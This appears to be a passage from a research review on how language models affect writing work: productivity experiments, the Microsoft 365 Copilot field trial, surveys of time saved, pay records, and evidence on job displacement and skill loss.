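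Being good at the job may not protect a freelancer. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which experienced, top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations fared no better than others. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models mainly threaten mediocre writers.

*A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) discusses the journalist Brian Merchant's interviews with hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. Merchant sees an old power struggle in which bosses use new technology as leverage to deskill and destabilise workers. On this account, AI's copy doesn't have to be as good as the copywriter's, as long as a manager can treat it as good enough. *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* (Willison, 2025) describes stories Merchant collected from copywriters, including one who felt valued before being relegated to editing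 AI text. Accounts like these show how replacement happens, but they can't show how often, because Merchant went looking for people who had suffered from it.

In regular employment, the people at risk may be those whom firms never hire. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment of young workers has fallen behind in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because of reduced hiring. The declines are concentrated where AI use tends to automate tasks. The paper finds no economy-wide displacement, which fits the idea that AI replaces some people and helps the rest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, goes much further, warning of large-scale displacement of white-collar workers within a few years.

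It is hard to tie any particular lost job to AI. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, notes that media firms keep quiet about their use of AI, partly to avoid public backlash and to protect their copyrights. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as patterns, not estimates of what AI caused.

### Worse text and weaker writers

The pessimistic view combines an argument about texts with one about the people who write them, though most of its supporters make only one of these arguments.

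Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) argue in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that when a writer asks for a light edit, the model returns a version closer to its own habits of style and opinion. The writer accepts it because it reads well, and readers receive something the writer didn't quite mean. They found changes in meaning even when they asked models only to correct grammar, although they tested small models less capable than today's best.

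Lijo's account of saved time helps to explain why writers accept such changes. He imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft, which contains two wrong figures. One checks it against the company filings and corrects it. The other likes the draft and sends it on. He appears to save far more time, but he has only moved the work to whoever finds the errors. Readers may also lose a signal of effort. Noy and Zhang point out that a written message used to show that somebody had put labour and thought into it, and people may value such messages less without that signal.

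The argument about writers draws on Althoff and Reichardt's model, in which people build skill by doing tasks that demand more than they can already do. A tool that lowers those demands slows learning, and average skill falls. In the model, simplifying tasks also narrows wage gaps and weakens the reason to learn, and verbal skills lose the most value.

*From Producing to Validating* argues that falling demand pushes freelancers to take shortcuts in learning just as the market values their existing skills less. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) found that some professionals let skills lapse, and some writers said that fast, casual content was taking priority over careful work. But professionals who saw AI as both a strong rival and a strong collaborator reported putting more effort into maintaining most kinds of skill.

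The two arguments can reinforce each other. A manager who rarely writes her own difficult emails may get worse at noticing that the polite version has dropped her complaint. This is plausible, but only a study that follows the same writers for a long time could establish it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites evidence against a general loss of skill. In a call-centre study, workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than before they had it, possibly because they had learned from its suggestions.

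### How several views can be true together

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers study different people over different periods and measure different things.

| View | People it mainly describes | Period | What its supporters measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for weaker writers | People who know their subject but write poorly | A single task, or the first months with a tool | Grades, speed |
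| Savings that dissolve in the job | Employees with many kinds of task | About two years | Pay, hours |
| Replacement | Freelance writers; young people entering exposed occupations | The years since ChatGPT's release | Commissions, hiring, employment |
| Worse text and weaker writers | Authors, their readers, and people still learning | From one edit to a whole career | Meaning, effort, unaided ability |

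Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, explain how one tool can have opposite effects on two people. Proofreading is a chore for a professor. If a machine does it, the professor can spend the time on more expert work. For an editorial assistant, proofreading is the expert part of the job. If a machine does it, more people can do the work that remains, and the pay falls.

Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Software took over the accounting clerks' simple arithmetic and filing and left them the difficult reconciliations, so their wages rose and their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost the skilled part of their work, and their wages fell while their numbers grew.

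This complicates the case for replacement, since a job that becomes easier can employ more people. But Autor and Thompson also find that an occupation tends to shrink when it simply has fewer tasks. An editorial assistant could face both effects, each of which would lower her pay. Her chances of keeping a job would depend on which was stronger.

People can hold more than one of these views without contradicting themselves. Brynjolfsson co-wrote both the call-centre study that supports levelling and the study of young workers' employment. Althoff and Reichardt use one model to predict narrower wage gaps, fewer administrative jobs and lower average skill. Freelancers can work faster with generative AI and still lose clients to it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with freelancers in Bangladesh, and most of those who used generative AI also said it was replacing human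 work.

Some of the conflicts are real, however. A grader and an author may disagree about whether a reworded email is an improvement. The argument that savings disappear depends on people handing over small pieces of writing and checking the results. A model that could write a whole report, with errors too rare to be worth checking for, would remove much of this limit on savings and strengthen the case that it can replace the report's author.

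### The points in dispute

1. Optimists expect a model to make a single piece of writing faster and better, especially for weak writers, while sceptics doubt that this holds once the text needs accurate facts and knowledge of the situation.
2. Researchers disagree about how much of the time saved on one text is left at the end of a working week, and whether any of it reaches workers as pay or free time.
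3. People who treat rewording as a reliable task assume that the author's meaning survives it, and Abdulhai and colleagues deny this.
4. Cheap, polished text may make reading easier, or it may leave readers with more to read, more errors to find and less evidence that anyone thought about the message.
5. Some expect people who delegate their writing to learn from the model's versions, and others expect them to lose the skill or never acquire it.
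6. For people whose job is text, the dispute is over how much of the lost work is due to AI, and whether cheaper text will create enough new demand to replace it.
7. Those who see the model as an assistant expect a person to go on supplying the facts and judgement, while those who expect wider replacement think workers will be able to hand over whole documents.

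## Does a single piece of writing get done faster and better?

In most controlled experiments on short pieces of writing, people with access to a language model finish sooner than people without it, and graders score their work at least as high. The size of these gains and who benefits most both vary a lot between experiments. Nearly all the experiments have people write something new from a brief, but workers more often ask models to change text they already have.

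### Experiments with newer models

Between September and November 2025, Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 Argentinian adults an office writing task. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, along with a short report that included a chart and a table. They had to reply, explaining what had gone wrong and proposing a solution. The researchers randomly chose who could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report loaded. The best answers earned supermarket vouchers worth about fifteen hours' pay at the minimum wage.

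The researchers wanted to know whether AI narrows the gap between people with different amounts of schooling. They compared people who had completed more than half of a university or college course with people who had completed less than half or never started one. Content counted for two thirds of each reply's score and writing for one third.

| | Less education, no AI | Less education, with AI | More education, no AI | More education, with AI |
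|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0 | 1.24 | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Writing score | 0 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.32 |
| Content score | 0 | 1.17 | 0.53 | 1.30 |
| Found the cause of the problem | 50% | 84% | 65% | 88% |
| Minutes taken | 10.7 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 8.9 |

Scores are given in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out results are, above or below the average of the less educated group without AI. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 1.24 moves a typical member of that group above almost nine in ten of the others.

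The less educated group with AI did far better than the more educated group without it. Among people who had the assistant, the gap between the two groups was about a quarter of its original size, and too small to rule out chance. Besides writing more polished prose, many more people with the assistant worked out what was wrong with the business.

The time savings were modest, about 9 percent for the less educated group and 15 percent for the more educated one. Participants still had to read the email and understand the problem, and a ten-minute task leaves little time to save.

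OpenAI's GPT-5-mini graded the replies, and it could favour text from a related model. As a check, two economics students who didn't know who had used AI marked a tenth of the replies by hand, and their marks closely matched GPT-5-mini's. With graders built on Claude and Gemini, the gap also narrowed by about the same amount. The researchers suspect that 13 percent of the people without the assistant used another AI tool, so the true benefit may be a little larger than the table shows.

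Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested whether better models help people more. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did a task typical of their profession, which took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each of them one of 13 models or no model. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by about 8 percent.

On analytical writing tasks, such as a memo recommending a steel supplier, however, grades did not depend on whether people had an early model or one of the newest. Experienced professionals gave people without AI an average of 3.5 out of 7 and people with AI about 4.35. Merali also had the models do the same tasks on their own. The weaker ones got between 3.3 and 3.7, so the people using them improved on the model's own work. The strongest got more than 6, so the people using those handed in worse work than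 the model would have produced alone.

Merali concludes that users limit the quality of what they get from a strong model by settling for a certain standard or by making good text worse. Participants may also have given the model only part of the brief, or written some sections themselves. The result is hard to apply to personal messages, because a model can write a supplier memo from the brief alone but can't write the manager's email about the late figures until she tells it what she wants to say.

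Some recent experiments no longer include a group that writes without AI. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, everyone wrote with a chatbot, and half the participants also had panels that helped them set goals and divide up the task. This design can show which interface works better, but not how much faster or better people write with AI than without it.

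### The experiment by Noy and Zhang

The most influential evidence on that comparison is an experiment that Noy and Zhang ran from 27 January to 21 February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, when about two thirds of the participants had never used it. The 453 participants were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, personnel officers and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their job and earned 10 dollars plus up to 14 more depending on quality. Three experienced people from the same occupation graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing whether the writer had used ChatGPT.

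Everyone did the first task without help. Half the participants then signed up for ChatGPT and learned that they could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for Overleaf, an editor for scientific documents that was no use for the task, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for a tool. The researchers used the first task to measure each person's ability and the second to measure the effect of ChatGPT.

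People not given access to ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average over the second task. People given access took 11 minutes (40 percent) less, and their grades were 18 percent, or 0.45 standard deviations, higher. Graders gave them higher marks for writing, content and originality. These figures measure the effect of being given access. The effect of using ChatGPT was probably larger, because one in five people given access didn't use it and between 10 and 20 percent of the other group did.

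A fifth of the participants had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, whether or not they had ChatGPT. This let the researchers check whether ChatGPT improved the text when it couldn't save time. Grades were 0.33 standard deviations higher with ChatGPT, a similar gain, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

#### Where the time went

Noy and Zhang saved a copy of each text every minute, so they could see when a large block of text appeared and how long the participant kept working afterwards. Of the participants with access to ChatGPT, 33 percent reported submitting its first answer unchanged, and 53 percent reported editing it first. Those who edited were active for 3.3 minutes on average after pasting, and most for two minutes or less. They typically filled in a placeholder or moved a sentence.

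The group with access to ChatGPT still took about 16 minutes on average. They probably spent much of that time reading the brief and instructing ChatGPT, and some of it writing without it, since the average includes people who didn't use the tool.

Editing ChatGPT's output had no visible benefit. People who spent longer editing did not get better grades, and graders rated the users' texts no higher than ChatGPT's raw output. People still paste text from models newer than GPT-3.5. In the Argentinian experiment, 64 percent of those who used the assistant pasted its full text into their final answer.

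#### Why the gap between workers narrowed

Without ChatGPT, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second. The correlation between the two grades was 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the group with access to ChatGPT it was 0.14, because the second grade mostly reflected ChatGPT's work.

People with low grades on the first task gained one or two points on the second and saved about ten minutes. People with high grades saved about as much time but kept the same grade. A low first grade is partly bad luck, so some weaker writers would have improved anyway, but Noy and Zhang measured the gain against weak writers in the other group, some of whom would also have improved anyway.

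#### What the experiment left out

The tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, which ChatGPT was good at. Participants didn't need to know anything about a particular customer or get precise facts right. Noy and Zhang considered testing accuracy, but having people look up one or two facts would have felt artificial, and checking every claim in an open research task would have cost too much. The pay also encouraged people to produce good generic text quickly. An employee who hopes for promotion may instead want to develop a recognisable style or show her boss how hard she works.

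The participants' experience suggests these limits mattered. Users rated ChatGPT's usefulness 4.4 out of 5 during the experiment, but two weeks later, people using it in their real jobs rated it 3.66. About a third of those who weren't using it said it was no help in their work, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. This objection is weaker now that models can search the web and read a company's files, but someone still has to give them access to the right information.

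### Help with text that already exists

Noy and Zhang's 40 percent is the time saved when writing a text from scratch. Suppose the manager takes four minutes to write her email and would need two more to soften it by hand. A chatbot that rewords it can save her at most those two minutes, minus the time she takes to paste the email in and read the result. If she would otherwise have sent the email as it was, asking for a politer version takes her extra time, though it may improve the email.

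There is little experimental evidence on rewording, because participants who start with only a brief have nothing to reword. In the Argentinian experiment, about two thirds of the 471 people who used the assistant asked it to draft the answer, and about 13 asked it to edit something they had written. Those who asked for edits scored about as well as those who asked for a draft, but the comparison isn't conclusive because the group was so small and people chose their own approach.

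Noy and Zhang showed 30 percent of the ChatGPT group the text that each person had written without ChatGPT in the first task, and offered them the chance to improve it with ChatGPT. Of these people, 17 percent had ChatGPT edit their text, a similar share (19 percent) replaced it with ChatGPT's own, and nearly two thirds did neither.

#### Fixing a harsh email

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, tested a task very close to the manager's request. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 British adults who already had ChatGPT accounts, encouraged about half of them to use it and told the rest not to. One task was to improve a harsh, unprofessional and error-filled email about a dispute at work. The group encouraged to use ChatGPT finished faster and scored 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale, or 0.61 standard deviations.

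GPT-4 graded the answers. To check its grades, two of the researchers each marked 100 answers, and they agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with each other. The grades depended on whether the mistakes were gone and the tone was more constructive. But the participants hadn't written the email, so none of them knew what its sender most wanted to get across.

The same people also judged which of two texts about a universal basic income was more persuasive, and answered questions about a difficult passage. ChatGPT users' scores rose by 0.4 points on the first task and by 1.4 on the second. The more time ChatGPT saved on a task, the less it raised scores. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users face a choice between finishing sooner and doing better.

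#### Translation

Translation is also a form of rewording. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) asked 300 professional translators to translate business, academic and literary texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, either with one of 13 models or without AI. A text took ten minutes on average without a model and just under seven with one, a saving of 31 percent. Translations done with a model were graded slightly higher, at 4.7 out of 7 against 4.5, but the difference could be due to chance.

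These averages mix small models with large ones. Translators finished 12 percent faster and scored 0.18 standard deviations higher with a model trained with ten times as much computing power. The best model in the experiment was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so professional translators would probably save more time with a current model than they did on average in the experiment.

The translators' grades rose with better models, but the consultants, analysts and managers in Merali's later experiment got the same grades whichever model they had. This may be because a translator can compare the model's sentence with the English original and tell when it is good enough to leave alone, while a manager working on a strategy memo has no original to check it against.

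#### People rewording a model's draft

Sometimes a person instead corrects what a model has written. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, gave 297 people with a background in computer science abstracts (opening summaries) of published research papers to edit by hand. Some got the published abstract, and others got one that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written from extracts of the paper. The researchers told only some of them where the text came from. Participants earned a bonus if at least two of three expert reviewers accepted the result, which required rating it better than the published original.

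When people didn't know the source, they changed GPT-4o's abstracts less than published ones, by about 245 characters compared with 310, and found GPT-4o's easier to read. People with doctorates, however, changed GPT-4o's abstracts more. Reviewers accepted 71 to 77 percent of the abstracts in every group, with no clear difference between those GPT-4o had drafted and those a researcher had drafted.

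Light editing was therefore enough to make a GPT-4o draft as good as an edited human one. But the experiment can't show whether the draft saved any time, since nobody wrote an abstract from scratch. The hard part of the work was also already done, because the research was finished and the extracts contained the facts.

#### How much the model writes

Other experiments vary how much of the text the model supplies. Hazra and colleagues summarise earlier work on this, including a 2024 experiment by Dhillon and colleagues. Single-sentence suggestions encouraged people to write original content, while whole-paragraph suggestions made them more efficient. More extensive help improved quality and speed mainly for less experienced writers, and raised concerns that people felt less like the author of the text.

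The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describes two other experiments of this kind. Li and colleagues had 379 people write an article of 200 to 250 words with GPT-3.5, either by revising its draft or by writing with its suggestions. People who revised a draft reported feeling less creative and less like the text was theirs. Chen and Chan had 355 people create an advertisement for a phone case, with the model either writing the copy or giving feedback on what people wrote. Feedback improved the work of people without marketing experience and did not make the experts' work worse.

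Feedback is fairly close to rewording, since the writer starts with her own text, but she makes the changes herself. None of these experiments took texts that workers had written for their own purposes and randomly assigned them to be reworded by a model, drafted again by a model from the facts, or left alone. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the gain from drafting applies to rewording, the most common use of the tools.

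### Which writers gain most

Weaker writers gained most in the studies by Noy and Zhang and by Cruces and colleagues, and the same pattern appears outside the laboratory. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied how a tool that writes cover letters affected how closely each letter was tailored to the job, comparing workers with and without access before and after the tool's introduction. Workers who had written well-tailored letters before gained less. For each standard deviation of earlier ability, the benefit fell by 54 percent of the average benefit. If that decline is linear, a writer nearly two standard deviations above average would gain nothing from the tool.

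#### Why the British experiment found no levelling by education

Haslberger and colleagues found that ChatGPT raised the scores of graduates and non-graduates by about the same amount, so it did not narrow any difference between them. The same was true of professionals and people in other occupations. The Argentinian experiment, whose result seems to contradict this, used a different task. Cruces and colleagues designed that task to be hard for people with less education. They point out that education made no difference to unaided performance in Haslberger's British experiment, which left no education gap for ChatGPT to close.

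This explanation fits the harsh email, where graduates had no clear advantage to begin with. It works less well for the difficult passage, where graduates scored clearly higher and ChatGPT didn't close the gap. The British participants also used the July 2023 version of ChatGPT, and all of them already had accounts, so they probably differed less from each other than the Argentinians did.

Age made more difference than education to how much people gained from ChatGPT. On all three British tasks, people aged 35 or under gained more than people over 50. The younger group had little or no advantage without ChatGPT, and an advantage of 0.3 to 0.7 points with it. So a tool that helps everyone can still create a gap between groups that did about equally well without it.

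#### When the weakest gain least

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and Moon with 349 Korean students who used GPT-3.5. The model made no overall difference to their reading and writing, but it lowered their mathematics scores, and the weakest students lost most because they couldn't tell a plausible wrong answer from a correct one. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in student mathematics. The same problem could still arise in office writing, for example, if a new employee asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract summary and doesn't notice that a deadline has changed.

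Some tasks favour stronger performers for other reasons. Roldán-Monés had 129 students prepare for a debating competition with GPT-4, and only the best debaters gained. Debaters have to choose arguments and defend them aloud against an opponent, so pasting in GPT-4's text isn't enough. Performance also became more uneven when the British participants judged the two texts on basic income. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that this task had no right answer and was harder to explain to ChatGPT, so skill in prompting mattered more.

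Skill in using the assistant also made some difference in Argentina. The more educated participants gave it more detailed instructions about how to reason through the problem, and 60 percent of them pasted its answer whole, compared with 70 percent of the less educated. Cruces and colleagues think this helps explain why a small gap remained.

#### What experts get out of it

A strong writer's grade has less room to rise, and a model can lower it. In Chen and Chan's advertising experiment, marketing experts produced worse advertisements when GPT-4 wrote the copy, because they stayed too close to its first version. This partly explains why the gap between experts and non-experts narrowed. Doshi and Hauser, whose experiment is also in the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, found that GPT-4's ideas improved short stories by less creative writers, did little for the most creative ones,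 and made the stories more alike.

Experts mostly gain time, as the best writers did in Noy and Zhang's experiment. In a study by Choi and colleagues, law students finished their legal drafting 22 percent faster with GPT-4. Strong and weak students both sped up, but the weaker ones improved more in quality.

Time savings varied among translators. Merali split them into a slower and a faster half, based on how quickly they had finished a first text without AI. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut the slower half's time by 21 percent and the faster half's by 5 percent. Merali calls the two groups low-skill and high-skill, but a slow translator may just be careful. A fast translator also has fewer minutes to save, and reading the model's version uses up some of the time saved.

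## How much of the saved time remains over a working week?

### From one text to a whole week

Noy and Zhang's participants took 40 percent less time to finish a writing task with ChatGPT, but office workers spend only part of the week on such tasks. Suppose someone works 40 hours a week, spends 8 of them writing, and uses a model for half of that writing. If the model cuts those four hours by 40 percent, she saves 1.6 hours, or 4 percent of her week. But a real report has to be right about the customer and the contract, and the model will sometimes get them wrong. If she spends a third of the saved time on corrections, about 1.1 hours remain, or 2.7 percent of her week.

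These numbers are made up, but they show how a large gain on one text can go with a small gain over a week. The calculation multiplies four quantities:

saving = w × d × g × (1 − c)

where w is the share of the week she spends writing, d is the share of that writing she gives to the model, g is the cut in time on that part, and c is the share of the saved time that goes on corrections. In the example, 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.67 comes to about 0.027.

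She would save 5.3 percent of her week if a better model cut the time by 80 percent instead of 40, or if she kept the old model and gave it all eight hours of writing. If corrections take longer than the time the model saved, c is greater than 1 and she loses time, as some of Epoch AI's respondents did.

Rewording probably saves less time than drafting does. If the manager has a chatbot soften 20 emails a week and saves one minute on each, she gains 20 minutes, which is less than 1 percent of her working week.

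The time saved is also limited because tasks directly exposed to chatbots make up only about 15 percent of labour across the economy. If everyone used a model for all of these tasks and saved 40 percent of the time on each, they would save 6 percent of their total working time before any corrections.

The average over all workers is even smaller, because it includes people who never use the tools. If 45 percent of workers save 2.7 percent of their time and the rest save nothing, the average worker saves 1.2 percent. Published estimates often differ because some cover only users and others cover all workers.

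### The Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment

The best measurements of real working weeks come from the Microsoft 365 Copilot field experiment, which ran between September 2023 and October 2024 (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*). Half of the 7,137 workers got the assistant, though they were free to ignore it. It could summarise an email thread, flag messages that needed an answer, draft text and write up a meeting.

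The random assignment was possible because Microsoft was then selling each firm at most 300 licences, so most staff would go without one anyway. Firms that joined agreed to assign at least 50 licences at random and to recruit at least two workers for each of those licences. Most firms kept to the assignment for six months.

Microsoft's software recorded what people did in Outlook, Word and Teams (its video-meeting program) before and after some of them received licences. The researchers compared how each licence holder's week changed with how the weeks of colleagues without a licence changed over the same months. They could not see the content of any email or document.

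Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, and its marketing team recruited the firms. Microsoft reviewed the paper for privacy, and the researchers say they had full discretion over the results. Random assignment protects the comparison within each firm, but the firms weren't typical, since all were large and keen to try Copilot early. People without a licence could use ChatGPT, so the experiment measures what Copilot added to the tools staff already had.

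#### Access and use

More than 90 percent of people with a licence tried Copilot, but the average person used it in only 41 percent of weeks. Weekly use peaked at 55 percent when the licences arrived and settled at about 37 percent in the last two months. The average worker used Copilot in 6 percent of weeks at one firm and 75 percent at another. People's employer predicted their use much better than their industry or how they had divided their time before the trial. The researchers suspect that training and management explain the differences between firms, but they had no data on either.

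Because use was low, the experiment gives two estimates of the time Copilot saves. One, the effect of access, compares everyone who got a licence, including those who never opened the tool, with everyone who didn't. An employer deciding whether to buy licences for a department needs this estimate.

The effect of use is harder to estimate than the effect of access, because people who choose to use a new tool differ from those who don't. The researchers therefore assume that a licence has no effect on people who don't use it, and attribute the whole saving to those who do. If 100 people get a licence, 50 use it and the group saves 100 hours a week, access saves an average of one hour a week per licence holder and use saves an average of two hours per user.

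#### Email

Before the trial, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email, more than a quarter of a normal working week. Copilot cut this time, but the published figures for the cut vary widely. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an early paper on 56 of the firms, measured only time spent reading email. The later paper, on all 66 firms, measured all time spent on email in Outlook. The researchers updated that paper in 2026, and Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* summarises the new results.

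| Version | Email time measured | Who counts as a user | Weekly saving with access | Weekly saving for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Reading only | People who used Copilot at least once a week | 12 minutes (7%) | 31 minutes (18%) |
| May 2025 | All email time in Outlook | People who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks | 1.3 hours (11%) | 3.6 hours (31%) |
| 2026 update | All email time in Outlook | Anyone who used Copilot in the second half of the trial, 80% of those with a licence | 1.4 hours (12%) | About 2 hours (17%) |

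The saving per user fell from 3.6 hours to about 2 between May 2025 and the update, but the saving per person with access hardly changed. The main reason is that the two versions define a user differently. The May version attributes the entire saving to people who used Copilot in most weeks, although someone who used it one week in three probably saved a little time too. The update also counts occasional users, so it divides nearly the same total among twice as many people. The 3.6-hour figure is therefore probably too high even for regular users.

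A saving of 1.4 hours is 3.5 percent of a 40-hour week, and a saving of 2 hours is 5 percent. These figures are close to those in the made-up example, although they come from direct measurements of email alone.

People with Copilot spent less time on email while replying to about as many conversations as before, roughly 13 or 14 a week, and no more slowly. In the January figures, people with a licence opened nine fewer emails a week and spent a few seconds less on each one they opened. Dillon and colleagues suspect that these users relied on summaries of long threads or searched for what they needed through Copilot's chat window. If so, some of the time may have moved to the chat window, where it would not count as time on email.

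Managers saved time mainly by reading fewer emails, while other staff spent less time on each one. Other staff also replied about 44 minutes (10 percent) sooner after first opening a message, but managers replied no sooner. These comparisons come from the smaller set of firms that supplied job titles.

These results don't isolate the effect of rewording, because Outlook's Copilot can also summarise, search and draft, and the logs record only the total time people spend on email. The reading results suggest that summaries account for part of the saving. It is unclear from these data how much of the rest came from writing faster and how much from handling email in fewer, longer sessions, as people with Copilot also did.

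#### Documents

Noy and Zhang's writers produced a whole text in one sitting, but in the Copilot experiment, the average Word document took more than a week from the first edit to the point where 90 percent of the edits were done. That time includes nights, weekends and days spent waiting for a colleague to comment, so finishing a day sooner doesn't mean saving a day's work.

The early paper reported a clear gain, with regular Copilot users finishing their documents almost a full day, or 12 percent, sooner and starting more of them. Using the full set of firms, but only people who had used Word regularly before the trial, Dillon and colleagues call the evidence on documents suggestive and put the gain between 5 and 25 percent. The average document was finished sooner, but by too little to rule out chance. People did not complete clearly more documents, and they did not spend less time in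 Word.

The clear gain was in documents that several people had worked on. These normally took 12 days, and regular Copilot users finished them about three days sooner. Documents that one person wrote alone took as long as before. The laboratory results would suggest the opposite, since a person writing alone is the one who can paste in a finished draft. The researchers think that Copilot may help people keep up with colleagues' edits and unfinished points, and that people may be more comfortable using it for that than for writing the text itself.

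#### Meetings

People used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program, mostly for summaries and notes, but they spent as much time in meetings as before, a little over five hours a week. They were very slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early.

One explanation is that when meetings become more useful, people fill them with more work. If Copilot takes the notes, a team may decide to discuss an outline in the meeting instead of passing it around afterwards. The researchers find more support for another explanation, that one person can change how she deals with her inbox but can't shorten a meeting on her own. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot.

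To test this, they compared people who had many colleagues with Copilot to people who had few, and found much the same results in both groups. But even in the group with more, only 37 percent of close colleagues had a licence, so the experiment can't show what happens when a whole department has the tool. It also tested the Copilot of 2023 and 2024, and current models can do considerably more, so its figures are reliable for the first year but only a guess for later years.

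### People who use Copilot a lot

More recent data suggest a different picture of what frequent users do with their time. Collab365 Spaces' *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions* summarises an August 2026 study in which Counts and other Microsoft researchers tracked activity across Microsoft's office software. People who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, or about five times a week, carried out 21.2 percent more actions in applications for documents and similar work, and 7.1 percent more in communication applications.

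This study is observational, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people to use AI heavily. They compared how people's activity changed after they took up AI with how other people's changed over the same period. This method accounts for some people always doing more than others, but not for other changes that happen at the same time as someone takes up AI. Someone who gets a large new project in March will probably create more documents and also use Copilot more often, whether or not Copilot has any effect.

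A count of actions also doesn't measure how long people worked or how much they finished. Someone who has a model write a draft and then spends the afternoon fixing it will perform many actions in Word.

If the association does reflect an effect of AI, heavy users spend the time they save on more document work. The Copilot experiment found no clear increase in completed documents, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Its average participant used an older version of Copilot in fewer than half of the weeks, while the heavy users in 2026 chose to use it about five times a week.

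### Pay and recorded hours in Denmark

A saving of an hour or two a week might be too small or too scattered to show up in pay. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this with Danish administrative records. In late 2023 and again in 2024, they surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to be useful, including journalism, accounting, teaching and customer support. The surveys covered about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces.

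Users said that chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their working time on average. In the first version of the paper, the researchers ruled out average effects of more than 1 percent on earnings or recorded hours. They estimated that 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gain reached workers as higher earnings.

If workers had received the full value of a 3 percent saving, the records would have shown it. If they received 7 percent of that value, their pay would have risen by about 0.2 percent, which is too little for the records to detect. The finding of "no effect" is therefore strong evidence against large gains in pay by the end of 2024, but much weaker evidence against small ones.

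Recorded hours are an even less precise measure, because Danish employers report the hours they pay for, and most office staff have contracts that fix these hours. An accountant who finishes her letters an hour early but stays at her desk until her usual time will have the same recorded hours as before. The records can't show whether she used that hour to do more accounts, to do the same accounts more carefully, or to read the news.

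### What workers say they save

Surveys are the only way to cover all of a person's work, including the parts that software doesn't record. They usually ask people how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Bick and colleagues asked this in a November 2024 round of the Real-Time Population Survey in the US. Workers who had used generative AI in the previous week reported saving an average of 5.4 percent of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The average across all workers, including non-users, was 1.4 percent.

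Among people who had used the tools that week, a third saved an hour or less and about a fifth saved four hours or more. Daily users were much more likely to report large savings than people who had used AI on only one day. The typical user probably saves less than the average of 2.2 hours, because a minority with large savings raises the average.

The saved time is spread even more unevenly because some groups are more likely to use AI at all. Americans with postgraduate degrees, and those who earn more than $200,000 a year, are about twice as likely to use generative AI at work as people without a college degree. Receptionists and medical secretaries, whose jobs involve a lot of routine writing, rarely use it. As a result, well-paid people who do routine writing as a side task get a disproportionate share of the hours saved on it.

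In a Bank of Korea survey published in February 2026, workers reported that AI had reduced their working time by 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. They produced little extra output and spent most of the saved time on leisure while at work.

If people keep most of the time they save, that would explain why firms see hardly any more output and have no reason to pay more, and why official records of hours stay the same. The workers are still better off, because their days are easier. But the estimate of leisure depends on people admitting in a survey that they are idle for part of the day. Some might not, in which case the true amount would be larger.

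### Government offices

Governments have run some of the largest trials of Copilot, and they have less reason than Microsoft to want a particular answer. The UK Government Digital Service gave the tool to 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024 and reported the results in June 2025. Users said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or 2.2 hours over a five-day week. These savings were self-reported, and the trial had no comparison group working without Copilot.

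The UK's Department for Business and Trade evaluated a trial of 1,000 Copilot licences over roughly the same months, and also watched people work. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than colleagues without it, although they saved very little time on the emails. They were slower and less accurate when analysing data in Excel. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, though measuring this was not their main aim.

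Staff in a smaller American trial used Copilot for fewer tasks than they had expected. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) compares the tasks that 124 people in a pilot at a state transport department expected to use Copilot for with those they later said they had used it for. Most expected to use it for a wide range of work. Use fell furthest short of expectations in producing charts, handling data and making presentations, where mistakes are easy to notice.

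Of all the tasks, emails and other communication came closest to the use staff had expected to make of Copilot. Among staff whose opinion of the tool stayed the same or improved, use matched expectations almost exactly. Among those who came to like it less, use fell short, but not by enough to rule out chance. An employer who predicts savings from how staff plan to use a model will therefore probably overestimate them, though by less for routine writing than for most other tasks.

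### Reports against records

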